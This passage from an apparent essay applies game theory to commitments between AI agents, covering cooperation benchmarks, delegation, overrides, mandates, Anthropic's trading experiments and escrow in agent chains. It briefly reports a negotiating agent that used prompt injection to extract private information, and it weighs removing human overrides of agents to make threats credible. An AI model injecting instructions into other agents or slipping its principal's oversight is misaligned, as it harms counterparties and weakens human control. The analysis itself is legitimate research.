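| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
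| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 |

The theorem shows that an equilibrium with the cooperative payoffs exists under every mechanism, so these differences need explaining. One reason for them is that universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem, like the folk theorem, doesn't establish which equilibrium will be played.

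The guarantees in the experiment also differed from one another more than the theorem suggests. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that players see the whole history, but the models saw only three rounds. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat to punish a defector need not be credible.

The mechanisms also require different reasoning from a player. Once a good contract is in force, a model only has to recognise that cooperating gives it a higher payoff. Under mediation, it has to recognise that delegating is safe, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Under repetition, it has to predict how the other player will respond in later rounds. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when there was no earlier defection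 to punish.

Reputation requires a model to predict how its current actions will affect the way strangers treat it, and the models gave each other little incentive to build a good reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58 percent of the explanations they wrote under reputation. Cooperation under reputation even tended to rise when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

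Another advantage of contracts and mediation is that one capable player can solve the problem for everyone, whereas under repetition and reputation each model has to find a good strategy by itself. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

Weak players account for much of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The average rose to between 99 and 100 percent under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell from 7 to 2 percent without a mechanism. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

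Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent of the cooperative payoff, which is possible only at the expense of others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 percent. Contracts also did worse than repetition in an additional game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to cooperation, so the players mainly need to coordinate. The average payoff in that game was 4.3 out of 5 under contracts and 4.8 under repetition, apparently because the contracts confused GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

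Tewolde and colleagues leave out one mechanism, commitment by a single player, because they hold that the other player's best reply would still be to defect. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of their trust game. If the second player could commit to sharing, the first would get 10 by investing and 6 by holding back, so it would invest. As in the advance-payment game, only the player that might betray the other's trust needs to bind itself.

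### Devices for real agents

In *CoopEval*, the experiment's software made every payment that a contract required and carried out every mediator's plan. Agents that do business on the internet need somebody to provide this service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists commitment devices among the systems that such agents will need. Some of these devices could connect agents to existing arrangements for people, such as escrow services, legal contracts and assurance contracts. In an assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter campaign, people pay the money they pledged only if enough others pledge too.

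Chan and colleagues expect software to be more useful than law in the short term. It is unclear how reliably a language model responds to the threat of a lawsuit, and a contract holds up only if there is evidence that the agent acted for a particular person or firm. With a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, one agent can lock up money under conditions that the other can read. A provider could post its deposit this way without a human intermediary. But the program can act only on information it receives. It can check whether a payment has arrived, but it needs a trustworthy source to report whether somebody has painted a building, which brings back the problem of proving a breach.

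Chan and colleagues also propose ways to reverse an agent's actions, for example when someone has manipulated it into making a payment. This protects the client but weakens its commitments. If the client can take back its 4 after delivery by claiming that its agent malfunctioned, the provider faces the same risk as with escrow that depends on the client's word.

Programs that read each other are further off, at least when the programs are large language models. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post, argues that systems built with present methods may stay about as opaque to each other as human brains are. It considers several substitutes. A much more powerful system could judge whether an agent's commitments are sincere, though running it might cost more than the agreements are worth. Agents that already trust each other could vouch for third parties. An agent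 could also put its commitment into a simple automatic mechanism outside itself, which others can understand without understanding the agent. A smart contract that holds a deposit is one such mechanism.

An agent must also show that the program it has disclosed is the one that runs. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor can issue a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which this kind of protection slowed language models on graphics chips by no more than 7 percent. The paper also notes that researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by measuring, for example, the timing of memory access.

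Such hardware would let an AI agent commit to forgetting, which people can hardly do. A seller of information can't let a buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then have it without paying. If the buyer sends an AI agent that runs in a sealed area, the agent can read the information, decide whether to buy it and, if it declines, delete what it has read. The buyer's promise not to use information it hasn't paid for becomes credible because the buyer can no longer use it. Forgetting could also weaken threats, since an agent that can't remember earlier offers can't punish anyone for them.

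A proof of which program is running doesn't stop the owner from switching it off. Chan and colleagues warn that if a commitment is made by changing an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it will take a certain action, its user can escape the commitment by shutting the agent down. The supplier's automatic cut-off can be undone too. If an employee can restore the service a minute after a refusal, the supplier again chooses between 2 and 0, and a buyer that knows this will refuse. A stake held by a third party is safer, because switching off the agent doesn't recover the money.

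## Does handing the decision to an AI agent make a threat or promise credible?

A supplier that would never cut off a profitable customer could leave the decision to someone who would. Schelling observed that a representative with its own incentives may do what its principal would not. Economists call the deliberate use of such representatives strategic delegation. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) cites a model in which a firm's owner gains an advantage over competitors through how it pays the manager who sets the firm's output.

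Economists found that delegating a decision reliably makes a threat or promise credible only if the other side can see the agent's contract and nobody can change it afterwards. Most AI agents meet neither condition, though they seem well suited to delegation because a firm can give them almost any instruction.

### A bonus that the supplier never pays

Suppose the supplier in the cut-off game hires an agent to deal with the buyer. Apart from its pay, the agent values the outcomes as the supplier does, so after a refusal it values continuing the service at 2 and cutting it off at 0. The supplier promises the agent a bonus of 3 for cutting off a buyer that refuses.

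| After a refusal | Supplier gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent continues the service** | 2 | 2 |
| **Agent cuts off the service** | −3 | 3 |

The agent prefers 3 to 2, so it would cut the buyer off. Any bonus above 2 has this effect. If the agent cared only about its pay, even a tiny bonus would be enough. If the buyer sees the contract and knows that it is final, the buyer compares 0 for refusing with 2 for accepting, and accepts. The supplier gets 5 and never pays the bonus. Since the supplier would have got 2 without the agent, it would pay up to 3 to hire one.

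A bonus is less useful for a promise, because the provider would have to pay it every time the promise worked. The provider does better to fine its agent 3 for keeping the money without delivering. The fine gives the agent the same incentive that the deposit of 3 gave the provider, so the agent delivers and never pays the fine. If the client can see this arrangement and nobody can change it, the client pays.

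### When the buyer cannot see the contract

A buyer may know that it is dealing with a supplier's agent but not how the supplier pays that agent. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether such a hidden contract can still commit the principal. He found that it leaves the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job.

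In the cut-off game, the buyer can't react to a contract it can't see, so the supplier takes the buyer's choice as given when it writes one. If the buyer is going to refuse, the supplier does best with an ordinary contract under which the agent continues the service. If the buyer is going to accept, the supplier can promise any bonus, because it won't have to pay it. That leaves the same two outcomes as in the original game: the buyer refuses and keeps its service, or it accepts.

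Levent Koçkesen and Efe Ok later reached a result that seems to contradict this. According to the summary in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008), delegation under a hidden contract can turn any Nash outcome of the original game into a sequential equilibrium outcome, provided that each principal gets more than its minmax payoff. This can include outcomes that rest on empty threats, which sequential equilibrium was supposed to rule out.

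| | Nash outcomes | Sequential equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier decides for itself** | Buyer refuses and keeps the service; buyer gives in | Buyer refuses and keeps the service |
| **Agent decides under a hidden contract** | Buyer refuses and keeps the service; buyer gives in | Buyer refuses and keeps the service; buyer gives in |

The two results agree, because Katz compared the entries in the first column and Koçkesen and Ok compared those in the second. Without an agent, the supplier itself would have to choose 0 over 2, and sequential equilibrium excludes that. An agent with a bonus of 3 has a good reason to cut the buyer off. Hiring it adds no new outcome, but it makes an existing one credible. (The buyer gets exactly its minmax payoff of 2 when it gives in, so the general theorem doesn't quite cover the cut-off game. We can check the equilibrium directly, though. Given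 that the buyer expects the bonus, it accepts; given that it accepts, the supplier can't gain by changing the contract.)

So the threat can work, but it isn't guaranteed to. If the buyer expects an ordinary contract, it refuses, and a supplier that had secretly promised a bonus would then lose 3 instead of gaining 2. The buyer also has a reason to expect an ordinary contract. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the buyer will refuse by mistake, the secret bonus costs the supplier 0.005 on average and gains it nothing, because the buyer never sees the bonus.

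The buyer can see that the supplier has hired an agent, and Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that this can be enough to make the buyer give in. Suppose the agent charges 0.5. A supplier that hires it under an ordinary contract and is refused ends up with 1.5, when it could have had 2 by dealing with the buyer itself. If the buyer assumes that the supplier had a reason to pay for the agent, it should conclude that the agent's contract is unusual, and give in.

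Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction because it involves inferring a player's plans from what the player has already done. Koçkesen and Ok ran into technical difficulties with the usual versions, so they proved their result with a related restriction on what the other side may believe. Under that restriction, a principal is certain to delegate if the agent is cheap enough and some Nash outcome would give the principal more than it gets by playing the game itself. In that Nash outcome, the other side must still respond sensibly at each of its moves.

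They point out that hiring an agent takes time and money, so it is unlikely to be a mistake. But the only use of the agent in their model is to change the other side's behaviour. A firm that puts an AI agent on its customer accounts probably wants to save on staff, and would do so even if no customer would ever refuse anything. A customer that meets such an agent therefore learns very little about the agent's instructions.

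Hidden contracts don't help the provider in the advance-payment game. If the client were going to pay, the provider would secretly leave the fine out of the contract, and its agent would keep the 4. The client knows this, so it doesn't pay. Katz's result implies the same thing, since the client never pays in any Nash equilibrium of the original game and a hidden contract can't add an equilibrium in which it does. The supplier's threat doesn't have this problem because, if the threat works, the supplier's agent never has to carry it out.

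### Tearing up the contract

Suppose the buyer can see the contract, but the supplier and its agent are free to change it. The buyer refuses anyway. Under the contract, the agent will cut off the service and collect 3 at the supplier's expense. The supplier can instead offer the agent a new contract that pays 2 for continuing. The agent would then get 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 3, and the supplier would get 2 − 2 = 0 instead of −3. Both gain, so they replace the old contract. Any payment between 1 and 5 would make both better off.

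A buyer that foresees this refuses from the start. The provider's fine fails in the same way. After the client has paid, the provider and its agent have 4 to share if they keep the money and 2 if they deliver, so they drop the fine.

Gerratana and Koçkesen explain why renegotiation is a general problem for delegation. Delegation changes the outcome only by making the agent act against the principal's interests at some point in the game. The agent and the principal would jointly gain by avoiding that action, so they have a reason to renegotiate if play gets there. If nothing hinders renegotiation, delegation can produce only the subgame-perfect outcomes of the original game, whether or not outsiders can see the contract.

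Gerratana and Koçkesen show, however, that some threats survive renegotiation when principals can see what their agents do but not what their agents are responding to. A seller may know that its agent has sold an item, for example, without knowing the exact price. Their example is a bargaining game in which an agent threatens to reject a low offer.

We can adapt their construction to the cut-off game. Suppose the supplier can see whether the service is running but not whether the buyer has accepted the price rise. The agent, which now cares only about money, collects the value of the contract with the buyer. It owes the supplier 5 if the service is still running and 1 if the agent has cut it off.

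| | Agent collects | Agent owes | Agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer accepts, service runs** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Buyer refuses, agent continues** | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| **Buyer refuses, agent cuts off** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

After a refusal, the agent prefers to cut off the service. It would do better still by asking the supplier to accept 1.5 instead of 5 and letting the service continue. The agent would then get 0.5 instead of −1, and the supplier would get 1.5 instead of 1.

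But an agent whose buyer had accepted would also gain from making the same request, because it could then keep 3.5 for itself. The supplier can't tell the two situations apart. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the buyer has accepted, it does better to insist on the original terms. The renegotiation then fails, and the threat remains credible.

A principal's ignorance of what has happened protects a threat only if the principal might lose by agreeing to new terms. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different option, and the agent of one of them threatens to insist on its principal's favourite. Whatever the other player does, the principal receives 2 under the original contract and would receive 2.5 under new terms that the agent can offer. The principal therefore accepts without needing to know what has happened,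 and the threat is no longer credible.

Gerratana and Koçkesen also point out that their result holds only if the other player's move never becomes verifiable. If the supplier could later check whether the buyer had refused, the contract could depend on the buyer's answer, and the threat would fail again. An AI agent usually leaves its principal a complete record of its messages, so the supplier could look up that answer. A firm that wanted to use ignorance as a commitment device would have to arrange not to have this record and convince the buyer that it doesn't have it.

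A contract can't simply forbid renegotiation, because courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause. In a New York case of 1919, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, propose a contract that makes renegotiation unattractive instead. It works as follows:

1. If the principal offers new terms, the agent can report this privately to a program that administers the original contract.
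2. The program tosses a fair coin and shows only the agent the result.
3. Depending on the coin, the program makes the original contract better or worse for the agent.
4. The agent accepts the principal's offer only if the coin went against it.

If the coin toss favored the agent, the agent rejects the offer and the principal is left with a more expensive contract than before. Attar and colleagues prove that the principal is then better off making no offer. They also wrote a working version as a smart contract.

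Their main model addresses a different problem from the supplier's. A principal wants a risk-averse agent to work hard but can't observe its effort, and no outsider is being threatened. The idea might carry over to a supplier that hires another firm to handle its customers. It doesn't help with an AI agent that the supplier runs itself, because the coin toss protects the contract only by making the agent's consent expensive, and the supplier doesn't need its AI agent's consent.

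### Instructions instead of pay

An AI agent has no salary, so the supplier writes the incentive into its instructions. The supplier might tell the agent to count ending the service after a refusal as worth 3 points, or simply to end the service if the buyer refuses. The supplier pays nothing for these points, so it gets 0 if the agent carries out the threat, compared with −3 if it used a human agent.

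The supplier can also cancel the AI agent's instruction for free by editing its prompt. A human agent who is entitled to a bonus of 3 can demand at least 1 for giving it up, and might hold out for more or argue over the amount until the deadline passes. So an AI agent is a weaker commitment than a human one, even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

An equally serious problem is that the other side usually can't see which model is running, let alone the prompt. The supplier's agent could claim to have orders to cut off any buyer that refuses, but so could an agent without such orders.

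Katz's paper suggests one way around this. He expected his two conditions to fail in most real cases, and found that when they do, parts of a contract that serve only to manage the agent may also commit it in its dealings with others. Firms have reasons of this kind to make their AI agents inflexible, such as protecting them from manipulation by other agents. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led the other agent to reveal private information.

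A supplier worried about prompt injection might give its agent a fixed price list and no power to make exceptions. The supplier would do this even if it had never thought about threats, so a buyer has some reason to believe that the agent can't give way. The buyer could still write to the supplier directly.

Prompt injection can also undermine delegation. If the buyer's agent can get the supplier's agent to reveal its prompt, the buyer can see a contract that was hidden. The buyer can even cancel the threat without the supplier's consent if its agent can insert new instructions.

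### What an override costs

An override is a principal's power to stop or redirect its agent without the agent's consent. Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier's agent has orders to cut off anyone who refuses, but thinks the supplier will override the agent with probability *v*. Refusing then gives the buyer 5*v* on average and accepting gives it 2, so the threat works only if *v* is below 0.4.

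The supplier always wants to step in after the buyer refuses, because it prefers 2 to 0. So *v* is the probability that someone at the supplier finds out in time. That probability may be small if the service stops the moment the buyer refuses. But if the contract requires 30 days' notice, the buyer has a month to call the sales director, and the agent's orders hardly matter.

An agent that has to consult its principal before it acts is in the same position as one with 30 days' notice. NDTV Profit, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Anthropic is considering how often its agents should ask users for guidance during a negotiation. If the supplier's agent has to ask the supplier what to do after a refusal, the decision goes back to the supplier and the threat is again not credible.

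Giving up the override would make the threat credible but would also leave the supplier unable to correct the agent's errors. Suppose that with probability *e* the agent mistakes an acceptance for a refusal and cuts off a paying customer. Without the override, the supplier gets 5(1 − *e*) on average. With an override that catches every error, it gets 2 for certain, because the buyer refuses. On these payoffs, the supplier should give up the override if *e* is below 0.6.

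That threshold is very high, but it holds only if a wrongful cut-off costs the supplier nothing beyond the lost contract. If the customer is a hospital that sues and wins damages of *D*, the supplier gets −*D* after an error, and the threshold falls to 3/(5 + *D*). That is 3 percent for damages of 95 and 1 percent for damages of 295. The supplier can gain at most 3 from the threat, so the possible loss doesn't have to be large to make the override worth keeping.

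The supplier can keep the power to override its agent but commit to paying a third party 3 each time it does. This fee works like the stake described earlier, so after a real refusal the supplier lets the agent cut the buyer off. If the agent has made an error, overriding it saves a contract worth 5, so the supplier pays the fee and is left with 2. Any fee between 2 and 5 would deter overrides after real refusals but still allow them after errors. The fee shouldn't go to the buyer, who could then earn 3 by wording its acceptance so badly that the agent took it for a refusal.

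A simpler way to make the provider's promise credible is to refund the client automatically whenever the provider stops its agent. This works like the contract with a withdrawal penalty described earlier, except that returning the payment is enough. The provider still prefers to deliver, which gives it 2 instead of 0, unless the job turns out to cost more than the client pays. Without the refund, a provider that overrode its agent would keep the 4, so the client would pay only if it thought the chance of an override was below 3/7.

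### Mandates, spending limits and attested code

A principal can make an agent's instructions visible by signing them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has considered giving agents digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. The Financial Times attributed this to a person close to the company, which declined to comment. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares the document to a power of attorney. Clubic notes that French law has had rules for such mandates since 1804 and that a representative can't exceed the powers it was given, but it also notes that an AI agent isn't a person.

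A signed mandate shows what the supplier wanted when it signed, but after a refusal the supplier can sign a second document telling the agent to continue. A mandate could commit someone to a threat only if withdrawing it carried a penalty, and the penalty would then be what made the threat credible.

Mandates should add more credibility to promises than to threats. If a provider's agent promises to deliver under a signed mandate, the client has evidence that the provider authorised the promise, and can sue if the provider keeps the money without delivering. If a supplier fails to carry out a threat to cut off service, nobody has a reason to sue, because the only other party is the buyer, which benefits from keeping its service.

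A mandate can also reveal too much. A supplier that read the buyer's full instructions would learn the highest price the buyer would pay, and could ask for exactly that. The buyer's agent would need to prove its authority to sign a contract without revealing the limits of that authority.

A spending limit commits the buyer's side. If the buyer's agent cannot pay the higher price, and the supplier knows this before instructing its own agent, a threat to cut the buyer off is pointless. The buyer will refuse anyway, so carrying out the threat would only reduce the supplier's payoff from 2 to 0. The limit has to be hard to raise, because if the buyer's agent can ask its owner for approval, the supplier's agent will suggest that it do so. The buyer also has to set the limit before the supplier irrevocably binds its agent. A buyer that sets it afterward gets 0 instead of 2.

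Attested code would go further than a mandate because it can show what is running now. The sealed processors described earlier could prove to the buyer that the supplier's agent uses a particular model with a particular prompt. This wouldn't establish what the agent will do, but a buyer with access to the same model could run it with the same prompt, refuse the price rise a few hundred times and count how often the model cuts the buyer off. If it does so more than 60 percent of the time, the buyer should accept the price rise.

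The supplier could still switch the agent off, so the threat's credibility depends on what would then happen to the service. If the service continues unless the agent ends it, switching off the agent after a refusal has the same effect as an override, and the threat is empty. If the service instead needs a new access key every month, and only the attested agent can issue one, switching off the agent would also end the service, so the supplier would gain nothing by it. This second design makes the threat credible, but a crash or a lost key would cut off all the supplier's customers.

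### What happened when people let agents trade for them

Anthropic's two trading experiments are among the few cases in which AI agents have made deals over real goods for people who had to accept the results. In Project Deal, the marketplace for office belongings, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted it to negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a custom prompt, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents therefore had fixed instructions that the other side couldn't see. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

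Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted one that would bargain hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this.

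The choice of model made more difference. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and in two of them it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Among items that sold more than once, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, so those with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed their disadvantage.

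The second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade on their behalf. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with other models and other instructions.

Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone got a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book that their owner ranked lower. But being ruthless raised an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for using Opus instead of Haiku. Realtid reports that warm agents did better than cold ones in Vaccaro's competition.

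Hidden instructions to be tough gained people very little, but this doesn't clearly support Katz. His result concerns agents that would do something costly if the other side refused, and it isn't clear that the aggressive agents ever would have. Starting with a low offer is a bargaining style, which an agent can drop two messages later. An agent with orders, visible to the seller, to walk away from any price above $10 would have been a closer match to the supplier's agent with its bonus.

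The experiments also left out the situations where credibility matters most. A seller's agent that failed to agree on a price kept the item, so it had nothing to threaten with. The owners handed over the goods themselves, and they were colleagues who would meet again. Anthropic says it didn't make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents working for companies might face very different incentives.

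Project Swap provides evidence on a more basic assumption, that an agent knows what its principal wants. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with those their agents had inferred from the conversation. Agents put pairs of books in the same order as their owners 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. Realtid reports that the researchers suggest certifying agents, as regulators license brokers, and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

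An agent that misunderstands its principal can commit the principal by accident. If the supplier's agent wrongly believes that the supplier would rather lose a customer than give a discount, it will cut the buyer off, just as it would if it were paid a bonus for doing so. The buyer doesn't know about the misunderstanding, so it has no reason to give in. The supplier ends up with 0 unless it discovers the misunderstanding in time to override the agent.

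The researchers could easily test delegation directly by having the same kind of agents play the cut-off game. They could vary whether the buyer's agent sees the instructions given to the supplier's agent, and whether the supplier can withdraw those instructions after the buyer's agent refuses. If the theory is right, buyers' agents should give in when the instructions are visible and final, and refuse when the supplier can withdraw them.

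## What happens to threats and promises in a chain of agents?

An agent that takes on a job may hand all or part of it to another agent, which may do the same. The agent that hands out the work is called the orchestrator, and the agents that receive it are called sub-agents. The client then relies on promises between agents it has never dealt with, and a device that makes one of these promises credible may not make the next one credible.

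### Two promises and one payment

Suppose the provider in the advance-payment game is an orchestrator that can't do the work itself. The client pays the orchestrator 4, and the orchestrator promises to pay a sub-agent 3 on completion. The work costs the sub-agent 2. The sub-agent sends the finished job straight to the client, who values it at 7 as before. Payoffs are listed in the order client, orchestrator, sub-agent.

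```
Client
 |-- does not pay .................................... (0, 0, 0)
 |-- pays 4 --> Orchestrator
                 |-- hires nobody .................... (-4, 4, 0)
                 |-- hires --> Sub-agent
                                |-- does not work .... (-4, 4, 0)
                                |-- works --> Orchestrator

|-- pays 3 ..... (3, 1, 1)

|-- keeps it ... (3, 4, -2)
```

Once the sub-agent has done the work, the orchestrator gets 1 by paying it and 4 by not paying, so it doesn't pay. The sub-agent would therefore lose 2 by working, so it doesn't work. The client would lose 4 by paying, so it keeps its money and all three get 0. As in the two-player game, they forgo a surplus of 5.

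The orchestrator could pay the sub-agent in advance, but the sub-agent would then get 3 by keeping the money and 1 by working.

The chain also requires more trust than the two-player game. A 57 percent chance of delivery is enough for the client, but the sub-agent should work only if it thinks the chance that the orchestrator will pay is above 2/3. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the orchestrator is honest. That would be enough for the client if the orchestrator did the job itself, but in the chain the sub-agent shouldn't work, so the client shouldn't pay.

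### Making both promises credible

A deposit made the promise credible in the two-player game, but it doesn't in the chain if the orchestrator loses it only when the client pays and gets nothing. The orchestrator keeps the deposit once the client has the finished job, whether or not it has paid the sub-agent. After the work is done, the orchestrator still gets 1 if it pays and 4 if it doesn't, so the sub-agent still doesn't work. A larger deposit doesn't help. With a deposit of 10, the orchestrator would turn the client away, because nobody would do the job and accepting the client's money would leave it with a loss of 6.

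The orchestrator could leave a second deposit, which it loses if the sub-agent does the work and isn't paid its 3. Each deposit has to be above 3, because an honest orchestrator earns 1 and could get 4 by cheating either side. It must therefore tie up more than 6 to earn 1, while a provider that does its own work needs a deposit of just over 2 to earn 2.

Escrow is cheaper if it pays both the sub-agent and the orchestrator. The client gives 4 to an escrow agent. If delivery is verified, the escrow agent sends 3 to the sub-agent and 1 to the orchestrator. Otherwise, it returns the 4 to the client. The sub-agent nets 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the orchestrator gets 1 if it hires the sub-agent and 0 if it hires nobody. The client gains 3 on delivery and loses nothing otherwise.

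| Arrangement | Does the orchestrator have a reason to pay the sub-agent? | Does the job get done? |
|---|---|---|
| No device | No | No |
| Deposit for the client's benefit | No | No |
| Deposit for the sub-agent's benefit | Yes, but it has no reason to hire one | No |
| Both deposits, each above 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Escrow that pays the orchestrator 4 | No | No |
| Escrow that pays 3 and 1 | It no longer has to | Yes |

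Most current escrow systems for agents pay a single provider. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines a job with a client, a provider and an evaluator, and only the evaluator can mark the job complete. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an escrow already in use that sends the whole budget, minus fees, to one provider's address. If that provider is an orchestrator, the escrow gives its sub-agent no added protection.

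The orchestrator could open a second escrow and put 3 into it for the sub-agent. This works if the orchestrator has 3 to spare and the two evaluators agree. If the second escrow's evaluator accepts the work but the first's rejects it, the orchestrator loses 3. Its average profit is 4(1 − *m*) − 3, where *m* is the probability of such a disagreement, so it takes the job only if *m* is below a quarter. A single escrow that pays both agents avoids this risk, but it lets the client see who does the work and for how much. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, point out that an agent may not want to reveal its supplier to its client.

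*BROCADE* (2026) uses a similar idea for projects with many principals and many agents. A broker collects the principals' payments and pays each agent directly if the project succeeds. By assumption, the broker has no interests of its own, so it does not face the temptation that our orchestrator does.

### Who checks the work?

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent in a chain check the work of the one below it and pass a signed report upwards. In our game, this would let the orchestrator cheat. If it can get its 3 back by declaring the sub-agent's work defective, it has the same incentive to cheat as before. Their framework partially remedies this by treating the work as accepted unless the agent that ordered it puts up a bond and challenges it. A panel may then have to decide. If the panel is right 80 percent of the time, a false challenge saves the orchestrator 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on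 average and costs it 0.8 times the bond, so any bond above 0.75 deters it.

Where a job can be checked automatically, the check can remove the orchestrator's discretion altogether. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for agents, reports tests in which an objective check blocked all 12 invalid payments and stopped the operator from directly rejecting good work. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a verified receipt for each step of a workflow, with escrow paying out only after a group of verifiers agrees.

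An accurate check can also punish the wrong agent. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, separates whether a job met its terms from who caused a failure. Orchestrators often give sub-agents only a summary of the task, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that context can get lost at every step. Suppose the summary is wrong with probability *g*, and the escrow agent checks the result against the client's original request. The sub-agent then earns 3(1 − *g*) − 2 on average, so it should refuse the job if it expects more than a third of such summaries to be wrong, even though it would follow its instructions exactly.

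Weak checks give the sub-agent a reason to put in less effort. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much text to let it generate, while the principal sees only the quality of the result. Suppose our sub-agent can cut its cost from 2 to 0.5 by using a cheap model, and the poor result passes the check with probability *s*. It then earns 3*s* − 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for doing the job properly. Escrow therefore works only if the check catches at least half of the poor results.

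### When one owner controls the whole chain

All of this assumes that the agents serve separate interests. If one firm owns both the orchestrator and the sub-agent, the payment of 3 stays within the firm. The firm gets 4 − 2 = 2 if its agents deliver and 4 if they don't, so the chain reduces to the two-player game. The promise to the client still needs something to make it credible, but the promise to the sub-agent doesn't.

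Many current systems are like this. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a main agent sends briefs to sub-agents and gets back reports. Nobody gets paid, and the sub-agents can't delegate further. The main agent's problem is that it can't see how a sub-agent reached its conclusions, so the designers have the sub-agents cite their sources. Tomašev and colleagues expect conflicting interests to become a more serious problem as agents come to act for different people and firms.

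A single owner can also choose what it rewards each agent for. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, a paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, had three small language models work on a question one after another. Each model saw either the previous answer or all earlier ones, and the last answer counted. Good answers take more computation, so a model that shares only in the group's success might leave the effort to the others. The paper therefore gives model *i* the reward

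*R*ᵢ = −*ℓ*ᵢ + (*ρ*/*n*)*C* − *P* · [*C* < *B*] + *γ*(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C*.

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the cost of model *i*'s answer, *c*ᵢ is that answer's score, and *C* is the score of the last answer. The *n* models split a group reward *ρC* equally. Each model loses *P* if the last answer scores below a threshold *B*, and gets a bonus that grows with both its own score and the group's. Liang and colleagues prove that if *ρ*, *γ* and *P* are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the group reaches the threshold.

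The proof relies on large rewards. One of its conditions is that *ρ*/*n* exceed every model's cost of one more point of score, even at the highest score. If that cost reaches 0.8 and there are three models, *ρ* must be above 2.4. That condition alone makes full effort worthwhile for the last model, because its score is the group's score and each extra point brings it more than 0.8. The theorem also states that every model contributes a positive amount, but this follows from an assumption that no answer scores zero.

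In the experiments, each model had its own policy, trained with the reward, that chose settings to steer the model's answers. With the models in the order Llama, SmolLM, Qwen, and each seeing only the previous answer, the group solved 93 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with the designed reward and 79 percent without it. Qwen alone solved 89 or 92 percent, depending on the prompt. The order mattered more than the reward. When SmolLM, by far the smallest model, went last, the group solved only 61 to 72 percent. These figures measure how good the answers were, and testing the equilibrium would require checking whether any model could have received a higher reward by putting in less effort.

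### A threat that several agents could stop

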